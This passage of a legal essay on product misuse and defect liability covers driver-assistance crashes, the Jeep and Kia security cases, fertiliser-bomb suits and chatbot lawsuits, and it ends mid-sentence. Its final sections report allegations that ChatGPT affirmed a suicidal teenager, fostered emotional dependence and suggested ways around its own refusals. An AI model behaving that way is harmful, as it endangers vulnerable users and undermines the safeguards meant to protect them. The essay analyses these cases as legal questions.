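The NTSB also criticised controls that had little or no effect on these two crashes. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, although neither driver in these crashes had done so. BlueCruise's hands-on mode worked at speeds up to 113 mph.

Speed mattered in the Philadelphia crash. The Mach-E had an optional feature that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruise speed, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. Even with the feature on, the car could have entered the 45 mph work zone at 65 mph. At 45 mph, the driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about 5, and emergency braking would have been more likely to help.

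The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to make its driver-monitoring system account for repeated short glances away from the road, recognise phones in the driver's line of sight and alert drivers soon enough to keep those glances short. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to reduce how much speeding the system allows.

In three of its recommendations, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require all new cars capable of Level 2 driving to have similar monitoring, record how the automation was working, and notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds that match what each system can handle.

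Both recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, not to cars already on the road. Later software may not have solved the problem either. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the March 2026 hearing that both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

Homendy also questioned the technology's safety benefit, saying that these systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements" (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). An IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars had found no lower crash rate with partial automation than with crash-avoidance features alone. Under the risk-utility test, the benefit to weigh against the risk is therefore mainly convenience, which drivers do seem to value. Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free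 Miles*, reports that they reached 1 billion miles in the autumn of 2026.

### Ford's reply and NHTSA's investigations

Ford responded that the driver in one of the crashes, the one in Philadelphia, was impaired by alcohol, and promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Police in San Antonio saw no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The NTSB found no pre-existing mechanical defect in either car, but it criticized the design.

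NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-012, after the two crashes. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25-001, which covers 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. Hope quotes the agency in *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* as saying that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors". NHTSA is thus examining what the car failed to detect, as in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Ford will probably defend itself by comparing its system with other carmakers', since it told the NTSB that its approach to false detections was consistent with the industry's.

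Few crashes are known. NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, but these counts include other Ford models used for comparison. In June 2025, NHTSA told Ford that it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, two of them fatal (NHTSA, 2025). That is about one collision for every 32,000 cars, compared with about one for every 9,600 in the Autopilot investigation, which covered 211 frontal crashes.

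The comparison is unreliable because Ford has limited information about crashes involving its cars. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterward from the NTSB. Its cars did not report airbag deployments to the company. By December 2025, Ford had sent NHTSA 35 reports of Level 2 crashes, while Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, had sent 2,439. Under *Wheels*, the government must show a significant number of failures, so it is harder to build a case against a company that collects little crash data.

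When the NTSB published its findings in March 2026, NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review the recommendations. It does not appear to have announced a recall since.

### Is drunk driving foreseeable misuse?

Drunk driving is foreseeable even though it is illegal. Ford lost *Lebouef* in 1980 over a crash in which a drunk driver had exceeded 100 mph. The standard in *Wheels* is likewise the expected range of real use, which plainly includes drunk driving. Crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver account for about 30% of traffic deaths in the United States and killed 12,429 people there in 2023.

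Driver assistance may also appeal to people who have been drinking. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Funk that people plainly buy the technology "with the plan of using it to help them drive home drunk". He cited no figures, but NTSB members shared his concern.

Congress has already treated drunk driving as a problem for vehicle design. A 2021 law gave the Department of Transportation until November 2024 to require technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger cars. NHTSA missed the deadline, having only asked for public comments. It received more than 18,000 and planned to finish analysing them by November 2026. The delay gives Ford an argument, since it is hard to call a car defective for lacking a safeguard that the regulator has not yet specified.

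BlueCruise took away one check on the Philadelphia driver's condition, although Ford could also argue that she might have crashed without it, as many drunk drivers do in ordinary cars. The Mach-E has a separate feature that monitors steering for signs of drowsiness and lack of alertness, and it works only when the driver is steering. The BlueCruise camera detects distraction, but not drowsiness or impairment.

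Her drinking was therefore foreseeable, but whether BlueCruise was defective depends on whether Ford had a workable remedy. A monitor that recognised the phone, or a speed cap in the work zone, would have applied whether she was drunk or sober, so Ford did not necessarily need an alcohol sensor. Prosecutors have charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in April 2026. A conviction would not settle whether Ford should have designed the car to limit the harm that drivers like her can do.

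## Hacked Jeeps and stolen Kias: misuse that is a crime

Deliberate misuse is the use of a product by someone who means to cause harm or commit a crime, which nobody has suggested of the driver in the Philadelphia crash. It gives the maker a stronger excuse. A carmaker can hardly deny that some drivers look at their phones, but it can plausibly say that a thief or a terrorist is responsible for his own choices. American regulators and judges have accepted this excuse for some products and rejected it for others.

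### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. They had given Fiat Chrysler their findings in advance, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*. The company had a software fix ready, but owners had to download it or ask a dealer for it. Within days of the demonstration, the company recalled about 1.4 million US vehicles. In *Jeep Hack*, Matthews (2015) cited a USA Today report that the company had acted under government pressure.

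Fiat Chrysler said there had not been "a single real world incident" of an unlawful remote hack, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability* reported that the company was also unaware of any related injuries, complaints or accidents. MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software* (2015) reported that the company pointed out that manipulating a car remotely without authorisation is a crime.

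Even so, FCA classed the flaw as a safety defect, telling owners in its *Important Safety Recall* notice that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". In a later version, it described the danger as unauthorised or unlawful access that could distract the driver and cause a crash without warning. By July 2017, FCA had remedied 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6%, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

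Because the company decided on the recall itself, NHTSA never had to prove a defect. Under *Wheels* it would have needed a significant number of failures, and there had been none outside a demonstration. NHTSA (2016) addressed this problem in an April draft of its enforcement bulletin, writing that even before any attack "it is foreseeable that hackers will try to exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities". A flaw that let an outsider reach the brakes, steering or accelerator might therefore require a recall even if nobody had exploited it.

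NHTSA's draft listed five factors for judging how serious such a flaw is: how long ago it was discovered, how much expertise an attacker needed, what equipment the attack required, how much the public knew about the system, and how long the opportunity for an attack lasted. The final bulletin, issued that September, put off the whole subject of hacking.

### Thefts without a recall

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right code from its key. According to the cities that later sued them, Hyundai and Kia fitted immobilisers to all the cars they sold in Europe and Canada but omitted them from many US models between 2011 and 2022. In 2020, teenagers in Milwaukee who called themselves the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos of thefts, and the crime spread across the country. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *In Re: Kia Hyundai Vehicle Theft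 Litigation* (2023) recounts this history as the plaintiffs alleged it. Thieves often drove the cars recklessly or used them in other crimes. In February 2023, NHTSA said it knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the thefts.

That April, 18 state attorneys general asked NHTSA for a nationwide recall. They objected that the software update the carmakers were offering might not work on every affected car and did not impose the legal duties of a recall. Kia replied that there was "no defect in the security features" and that the cars met every federal standard (NPR, 2023).

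NHTSA turned the attorneys general down in June. Its acting associate director for enforcement, Cem Hatipoglu, wrote that the agency "has not determined that this issue constitutes either a safety defect or noncompliance". According to NBC News' *Feds decline to recall vulnerable Hyundai and Kia vehicles*, he reasoned that the federal standard does not require immobilisers and "does not contemplate actions taken by criminal actors" who break into the car's ignition.

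Both reasons address noncompliance better than a defect. A car can meet every standard and still have a defect, and NHTSA had written in its 2016 draft that it could order recalls whether or not a standard covers the technology. The agency had to decide separately whether leaving the cars so easy to steal created an unreasonable risk of accidents.

The second reason is also odd because the standard is meant to prevent theft. *NHTSA's (Not/Can't Be) On It*, by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, argued that the government had adopted the standard in 1968 precisely because casual thieves were taking easy targets and endangering other people on the road. The firm had petitioned NHTSA in April 2023 to toughen the standard's compliance test. That autumn, it sent the agency more evidence of continuing harm in its updated *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend FMVSS 114* (2023).

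### When a crime breaks the chain

In a damages suit, a maker will usually argue that the criminal, not the product, caused the harm. Lawyers call the crime an intervening act. If it relieves the maker of liability, they call it a superseding or supervening cause.

The Indiana Court of Appeals stated the general rule that a crime does not break the chain of causation if the defendant might reasonably have foreseen it when the defendant was negligent. The court cited a 1901 case in which a city had left a bridge abutment unguarded. The city was liable for an accident there even though a cyclist had contributed to it by riding illegally on the bridge's sidewalk.

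Two suits over fertiliser bombs show how far judges will go to protect a maker. The first followed the 1995 bombing of the Murrah Building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had made the fertiliser. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma dismissed the case before trial in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996). Under Oklahoma law, a later act relieves the original wrongdoer of liability if it is independent of the first act, enough by itself to cause the result, and not reasonably foreseeable.

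Judge David Russell held that the bombing met all three conditions. It was independent because a fertiliser seller does not invite anyone to bomb a building. It was adequate by itself to cause the injuries because the bombers caused them directly, even if the product made their crime easier.

Foreseeability was harder to decide, because the victims alleged that ICI employees had attended an industry symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker raised the danger of deliberate explosions. Russell accepted that the company could have foreseen that someone, somewhere in the United States, might make a bomb from such a product, but he ruled that this was too general. The seller was a farm cooperative in Kansas, and its typical customer was a farmer. The judges in *Wheels* had made a similar distinction about the few owners who might grossly overload their trucks.

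The second suit concerned the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued three companies that it said had made or sold the fertiliser. It appeared to have a strong case under the risk-utility test. It alleged that in 1968 an inventor had patented a way to make one of the fertilisers non-detonable, that the process added only nominal cost, and that anyone could use it for free from 1985. Britain and Ireland had tightened their rules on fertiliser after terrorist bombings. The trial judge said at a hearing that he expected a jury to side with the Port Authority.

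He dismissed the case anyway, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* (1999). The judges held that the supplier of a raw material that is not itself dangerous has no duty to stop a buyer from turning it into something dangerous. They also held that a maker has no duty to prevent a criminal misuse "entirely foreign to the purpose for which the product was intended". They declined to require the companies to tell distributors to check why buyers wanted the fertiliser, because no earlier case supported such a duty.

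The Port Authority pointed to earlier bombings, but the Third Circuit called another one a remote possibility. It held that the companies' own knowledge was irrelevant, because the test under New Jersey law is what the industry could reasonably have expected. This is the least convincing part of the opinion. If several governments had already regulated a product because terrorists used it in bombs, the industry had some reason to expect another bombing.

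The decision did not depend on that point, however. The judges treated whether a duty existed as a question of fairness and public policy for them to settle, and thought it "grossly unfair" to make fertiliser companies guard against terrorism. For New York law, they relied partly on a case about a poisoner who had tampered with Tylenol capsules. The drug's maker owed no duty to design against such tampering, even though someone had committed the same crime four years earlier. The fertiliser makers won because judges ruled on duty before any jury could weigh the cost of the additive against the risk.

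### The theft suits

Hyundai and Kia sought the same result in their *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint* (2023), calling the thefts "unforeseeable superseding causes" and blaming an unprecedented social-media trend. Judge James Selna, who oversaw the combined litigation in California, rejected the argument twice in November 2023.

The first ruling concerned several hundred insurers seeking to recover more than $1 billion in claims. Insurance Journal reported that Selna thought the insurers had adequately alleged that leaving anti-theft devices out of 14.3 million cars made thefts foreseeable. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Can't Escape Insurers' Claims Over Theft-Prone Cars* quotes him as putting the fault "almost entirely on the Defendants" because they had decided whether to fit the device.

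Two days later Selna let 17 cities and towns proceed with nearly all their claims for the cost of dealing with the thefts. "Theft is the very foreseeable conduct that anti-theft devices specifically protect against," he wrote. Earlier courts had excused car owners who left their keys inside, but he thought a company selling millions of unprotected cars was in a different position. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California also held that the videos did not break the chain of causation, and that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability in state courts.

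The makers appealed. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025) let the negligence claims continue under Wisconsin and Ohio law. In Wisconsin, everyone owes a duty of ordinary care to anyone they might foreseeably harm. Ohio's supreme court had already let Cincinnati sue gun makers over how they designed and distributed their products. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a duty to design one's own product with care differs from a duty to protect people from criminals. The ruling does not set a precedent, and the Ohio cities won only in part. A week earlier, according to Midpage's *In Re: Kia Hyundai Vehicle Theft Litigation* (2025), Selna had let plaintiffs amend their claims, but only for harm specific to the public bodies.

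Judge Bridget Bade dissented, arguing that federal law overrode the claims. In her view, regulators had deliberately written the theft standard to let carmakers choose their own technology, and two Supreme Court decisions bar state courts from taking away that choice. The cities replied that they wanted reasonable protection of any kind, but Bade counted only four references to "equivalent" technology in their 543-paragraph complaint. Her colleagues declined to consider the issue, so it could still defeat the suits.

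New York could also decide the other way. The Ninth Circuit issued a separate order the same day, *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), asking New York's highest court whether the makers owed the state's cities a duty of care. The New York Court of Appeals (2025) agreed to answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had already urged the Ninth Circuit not to base a duty to prevent other people's crimes on foreseeability alone, an argument close to the reasoning in the Tylenol case. The New York court accepted a brief from the Chamber in March 2026, while *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2026) was still pending.

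The states obtained through a settlement some of what NHTSA had refused them. In December 2025, a coalition of 36 attorneys general announced an agreement that gives owners of vulnerable cars a free anti-theft update and compensates eligible owners for theft-related costs (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025). In the version filed with the Vermont Superior Court (2025), the states called the thefts the "direct and foreseeable result" of a business decision. Hyundai and Kia denied any wrongdoing, and no jury has decided the dispute.

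### Flaw, cost and control

It is hard to find one rule that fits all these outcomes.

| | Safer design or fix | Maker's control after sale | Known harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Software update | Could block remote access over the network | None | Recall |
| Kia and Hyundai | Immobiliser, or a later update for many cars | Little | At least eight deaths by February 2023 | Recall refused, suits allowed, settlements |
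| Fertiliser | Cheap additive, according to the plaintiffs | None | Rare bombings, some with many deaths | Suits dismissed |

The type of flaw explains part of the pattern. A hacker could have interfered with the Jeep's controls while its owner was driving. A stolen Kia steers and brakes normally, and the danger comes mostly from the thief's driving. NHTSA wrote in its 2016 draft that failures must be attributable to the vehicle rather than the driver, which would count in Kia's favour. But a theft standard makes sense as a safety rule only if a car's design can reduce the danger from thieves. On the draft's own factors, the Kia flaw also looks worse than the Jeep's, because teenagers were exploiting it, while it took two professional researchers to demonstrate the Jeep's. Fertiliser differs from both because the bombers had to turn it into an explosive, whereas the thieves only had to drive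 the cars.

Cost does not separate the cases well. The insurers' claims alone come to

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{14{,}300{,}000} \approx \$70 \text{ per car}$$

Under Learned Hand's formula, it would be unreasonable to leave out an immobiliser that cost less than this and prevented nearly all the thefts, even before counting any deaths. Selna gave weight to the cities' argument that the burden on the makers was slight. But the Port Authority also alleged a cheap fix, and it lost. The cost of a precaution matters only after a court decides that the maker had a duty to consider it.

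The Third Circuit gave weight to the fertiliser companies' lack of control over their product after they sold it. Hyundai and Kia had little more control over a car parked in Milwaukee, yet the suits against them survived because of what they had left out of the cars at the factory. Control after the sale more clearly affects the remedy. MotorwayAmerica reported that Fiat Chrysler blocked some of the remote access over the network, with no action needed from owners or dealers, whereas a fertiliser company cannot alter a bag it has already sold.

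Sometimes another company is easier to hold responsible. In June 2018, NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of Autopilot Buddy, an accessory that defeated Autopilot's check for hands on the wheel. In its 2016 draft, the agency had asserted authority over accessories and additions to cars as well as the cars themselves. A driver who used the device was misusing Autopilot but using the device as intended, so its seller could not blame misuse. Tesla could also have changed the check with a software update.

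The frequency of the crime explains the court decisions better than cost or control does. Car theft is common, and thefts of these models had become an epidemic, while the Port Authority could cite only scattered bombings over several decades. But frequency makes NHTSA's two decisions harder to understand, because the Jeeps were recalled although no attacks had occurred, while the agency refused to seek a Kia recall after at least eight deaths. The decisions probably differed partly because Fiat Chrysler agreed to call its flaw a defect and Kia did not. To force a Kia recall, the government would have had to persuade a judge that the *Wheels* rule on foreseeable abuse by owners also covers abuse by thieves.

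## Misuse as a defence in court: Tesla, Character.AI and OpenAI

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla blamed its own customer, whereas Hyundai and Kia had blamed thieves for the harm done with their cars. The driver admitted nearly everything Tesla said about him, so the company had plenty of evidence.

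George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, on the night of 25 April 2019. The road has two lanes, no central divider and little lighting. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee kept his foot on the accelerator and drove at 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

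McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He knew that the car would not stop for signs. These admissions appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial.

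The order also sets out facts that hurt Tesla. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car gave no audible warning and did not brake. In the three months that McGee had owned it, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from being locked out again. Tesla had recorded his misuse but had not retrained him or significantly restricted his use of the system.

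### Three alleged design defects

WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by a law firm that defends companies, describes the challenge for Tesla's side as showing that misuse, rather than the car's design, caused the crash. The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, answered with two expert witnesses, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, who faulted Autopilot for working on roads outside its operational design domain, for checking the driver's attention only through the steering wheel, and for not braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Moore also thought Tesla could have prevented the crash by suspending Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns. Tesla introduced a similar suspension in its 2023 recall.

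In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that "no car can be foolproof". Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted. Its own expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year. Bloom let the jury hear about the night-time tests, in which the cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph. She excluded a daytime series at 25 mph because it was too unlike the crash.

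The state-of-the-art argument is strong against the braking claim. Tesla had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the plaintiffs did not identify a 2019 car that would have stopped for the Tahoe. The argument is much weaker against the other two claims, because Cadillac's Super Cruise already restricted drivers to suitable roads and used a camera to monitor their faces, and the NTSB had recommended road limits to Tesla in 2017. The risk-utility test does not require that an existing car had already combined every feature.

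Causation was the plaintiffs' hardest problem. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, McGee might still have dropped his phone and looked for it while driving by hand. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings claimed that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, but she conceded that no study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped items more often than others, and that she could only speculate about what he would have done without the system.

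Bloom held that this was enough for a jury. Under Florida law a defect must be a substantial cause of an injury, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. The plaintiffs did not have to rule out every chance that McGee would have crashed anyway. The insurance institute's field trials of phone use give Cummings some independent support, though they did not measure McGee's behaviour on the night of the crash.

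Bloom dismissed two other claims before they reached the jury. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Bloom called this argument "specious", because they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from what Tesla intended. By the same reasoning, most complaints about an AI model would be claims about design or warnings, since every user of a given version gets the same software. She also dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Tesla had made no statement to the two victims that they could have relied on.

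### The manual McGee had not read

Tesla's owner's manual limited Autosteer to certain roads, called for "a fully attentive driver", told owners never to depend on the car to brake, and repeatedly mentioned injury and death. McGee admitted that he had not read it. In Florida, that usually defeats a claim about inadequate warnings, because better wording would not help someone who doesn't read the manual.

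The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida nevertheless let the claim go forward. A driver's failure to read a warning does not protect the maker if he missed it because of how the maker presented it. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that the warnings were hard to get to. McGee did see messages telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they did not mention the risk of injury or death. Bloom therefore classed them as instructions, which do not satisfy a duty to warn.

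Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, since every licensed driver knows to watch the road. Bloom thought this argument addressed the wrong danger, because a driver may know that inattention is dangerous and still believe that the car will protect him. McGee had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes", and Tesla's surveys had found that a significant number of consumers took the name to mean that the car could drive itself. Elon Musk had also claimed that Autopilot was safer than human drivers.

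### What 33% means

Under comparative fault, a jury first works out the whole loss and then divides it among those who caused it. The jury in *Benavides* put the whole loss at about $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla owed its own share:

$$0.33 \times \$129 \text{ million} \approx \$42.6 \text{ million}$$

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the two parts as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, and McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. That brought the total to about $243 million.

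Misuse failed as a complete defence, but it reduced the amount Tesla owed by about $86 million. The plaintiffs, who had misused nothing, lost that money because they could not collect McGee's share from Tesla. McGee was not a defendant in the trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first of the Autopilot cases in which the victim was a third party. If McGee himself had been injured and had sued, he would have recovered a third of his loss in some states and nothing in the many others that bar a plaintiff who is more than half at fault.

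A jury can find the driver twice as responsible as the maker and still hold the maker liable, but a regulator cannot divide responsibility this way. NHTSA has no procedure for finding a car partly defective. It either has grounds for a recall or it doesn't, which may help explain why it accepted Tesla's countermeasures in 2017, when most of the blame for the Williston crash seemed to lie with the two drivers.

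The percentages measure responsibility for one crash, not how defective the car was. Before dividing responsibility, the jurors had to decide whether a defect or an inadequate warning had substantially contributed to the injuries. Their verdict required Tesla to pay two sets of plaintiffs but not to change any cars, whereas the recall covered two million.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending after the Chamber filed its brief in July 2026.

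*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber wrote with three other business groups, argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding a safety feature, since a company that offered no driver assistance would not have faced such a suit. The brief warns that if juries can demand further safeguards around every new feature, makers will leave the features out. The groups also say that extra safeguards create problems of their own, such as more false braking in a car that reacts to objects outside its lane.

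The point about false braking is fair, and Ford made it too, but it doesn't apply to road limits or driver monitoring, which do not make a car brake. The argument about innovation assumes that Autopilot improved safety, which neither NHTSA's data nor Tesla's has established. It is also too broad, because any maker, including the maker of the Mercury Cougar in *Lebouef*, could say that it would have been less likely to be sued if it had sold a simpler product.

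Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of wrongdoing comparable to manslaughter. Tesla relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in a suit over the Delray Beach crash, on a record Tesla calls materially identical. If the Eleventh Circuit upholds any punitive damages, Tesla wants it to apply a state cap of three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million on the present figures. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits them to the compensatory amount, about $43 million.

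Tesla says that irrelevant evidence inflamed the jury, including accusations that it had concealed crash data. Bloom had found before the trial that Tesla did not withhold or destroy evidence in bad faith. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A manufacturer that blames misuse usually holds the records of what the user did, and a plaintiff who cannot get them will have difficulty rebutting that defence.

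### Is a chatbot a product?

Nobody disputed that a Tesla is a product, but courts must first decide whether a chatbot is one, because design-defect law covers products and generally excludes services and ideas. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that courts have excluded professionals such as doctors and architects, who are liable only if they were careless or meant harm. Courts have also relied on whether a thing is tangible. She thinks both tests suit AI badly and that courts should ask whether something exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

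A Florida federal court took a more traditional approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that his death resulted from his use of Character.AI, an app where people talk with AI characters that users create. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the court did not find that the app had harmed anyone.

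In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, Sayidali compares the court's approach to separating a book, which is a product, from the poems in it, which are ideas. Courts in earlier suits over Grindr and Instagram had separated the app from its users' messages. The judge in *Garcia* did the same, allowing claims about the app's design but not claims about the ideas in the conversations. The alleged design flaws included a lack of age checks, a lack of effective tools to exclude indecent content, and the deliberate use of human-like mannerisms.

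The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a social network. People write the messages on Instagram, whereas a chatbot company's own model generates half the conversation. An age check is plainly part of the design, but a human-like manner exists only in the words the model produces, so the same sentence can be both evidence of a design choice and protected content. The ruling also concerned a finished consumer app. A company that sells access to a bare model, or publishes its weights, could still argue that it has supplied something different.

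### The "zone of risk" and Google's part

Garcia also claimed negligence, so she had to show that the defendants owed her son a duty of care. To decide this, Florida courts ask whether a defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk", an area in which someone might reasonably be expected to get hurt, and whether the defendant could control that risk.

The judge found Garcia's allegations sufficient. Garcia had pointed to research on the dangers of human-like design, some of it written by the defendants, as well as children's greater vulnerability to manipulation and Google's internal research on the risks of Character.AI. These allegations concerned the everyday use of the product by teenagers talking to a chatbot, whereas the judge in the Oklahoma City suit had found the risk of a bombing too general to count. But Sayidali notes that Florida sets a low threshold for duty and that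 other states may not follow it.

Garcia sued Google, which had not sold the app, as a component supplier, a company that makes a part for someone else's product. Such a supplier can be liable if the part is defective. It can also be liable for a sound part if it took a substantial role in building that part into the finished product and the combination was defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and cloud computing to Character.AI, and that its language model was central to the chatbot's human-like qualities. The court let the claim proceed.

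Sharkey had seen a precedent for this kind of claim in a Supreme Court case about turbines. The manufacturer sold the turbines without asbestos, and other companies' asbestos parts were added later, but the Court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to act once it learns that others are retraining its product on abusive material. The turbine ruling was about maritime law and applied only to manufacturers with reason to know of the danger. A claim against the developer of a general-purpose model may therefore depend on what the developer knows about its customers' products. Google allegedly had close ties to Character.AI, whereas a developer with thousands of customers may never have met them.

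Garcia's case will not reach a jury, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Later plaintiffs can still use the ruling as an example, but it is one trial judge's view of untested allegations. It has already had some influence in car law. When Bloom considered Tesla's warnings a month after the ruling, she cited *Garcia* to support the point that a user's own knowledge of a product's risks can defeat a claim, which helps defendants.

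### OpenAI pleads misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o, the model he was using, to keep people engaged and emotionally dependent by remembering personal details, imitating empathy and tending to affirm whatever the user said. They also allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to launch ahead of Google, and in an amended complaint they accuse it of loosening its rules on conversations about self-harm.

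According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. If that is right, OpenAI had a record of the danger to Adam, just as Tesla had a record of McGee's inattention in his 23 strikeouts.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company pointed to its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, forbid using the service for self-harm or evading its safeguards, and tell users not to treat its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that Adam's difficulties had begun long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

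The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting a boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to behave. The family also alleges that the chatbot had suggested how to get around its refusals. OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard was working, while the family can cite them as evidence that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and let the conversations continue.

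### Can terms of use make a known behaviour unforeseeable?

The word "unforeseeable" matters because, under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker proves that the misuse was so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable to the maker. The list of defences itself, which runs from "misuse" to "improper use", may be little more than caution, since lawyers often plead every defence available.

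A ban in the terms of use is poor evidence that a misuse was unforeseeable. A company that forbids something has usually thought of it, and one that builds software to detect it certainly has. Tesla's 2017 answers to NHTSA also showed that it had foreseen misuse, since they listed the kinds its engineers had planned for. If foreseeability depends on how people actually use a product, as in *Wheels*, a contract can't make a common behaviour unforeseeable.

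OpenAI's own figures show how common the behaviour is. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to

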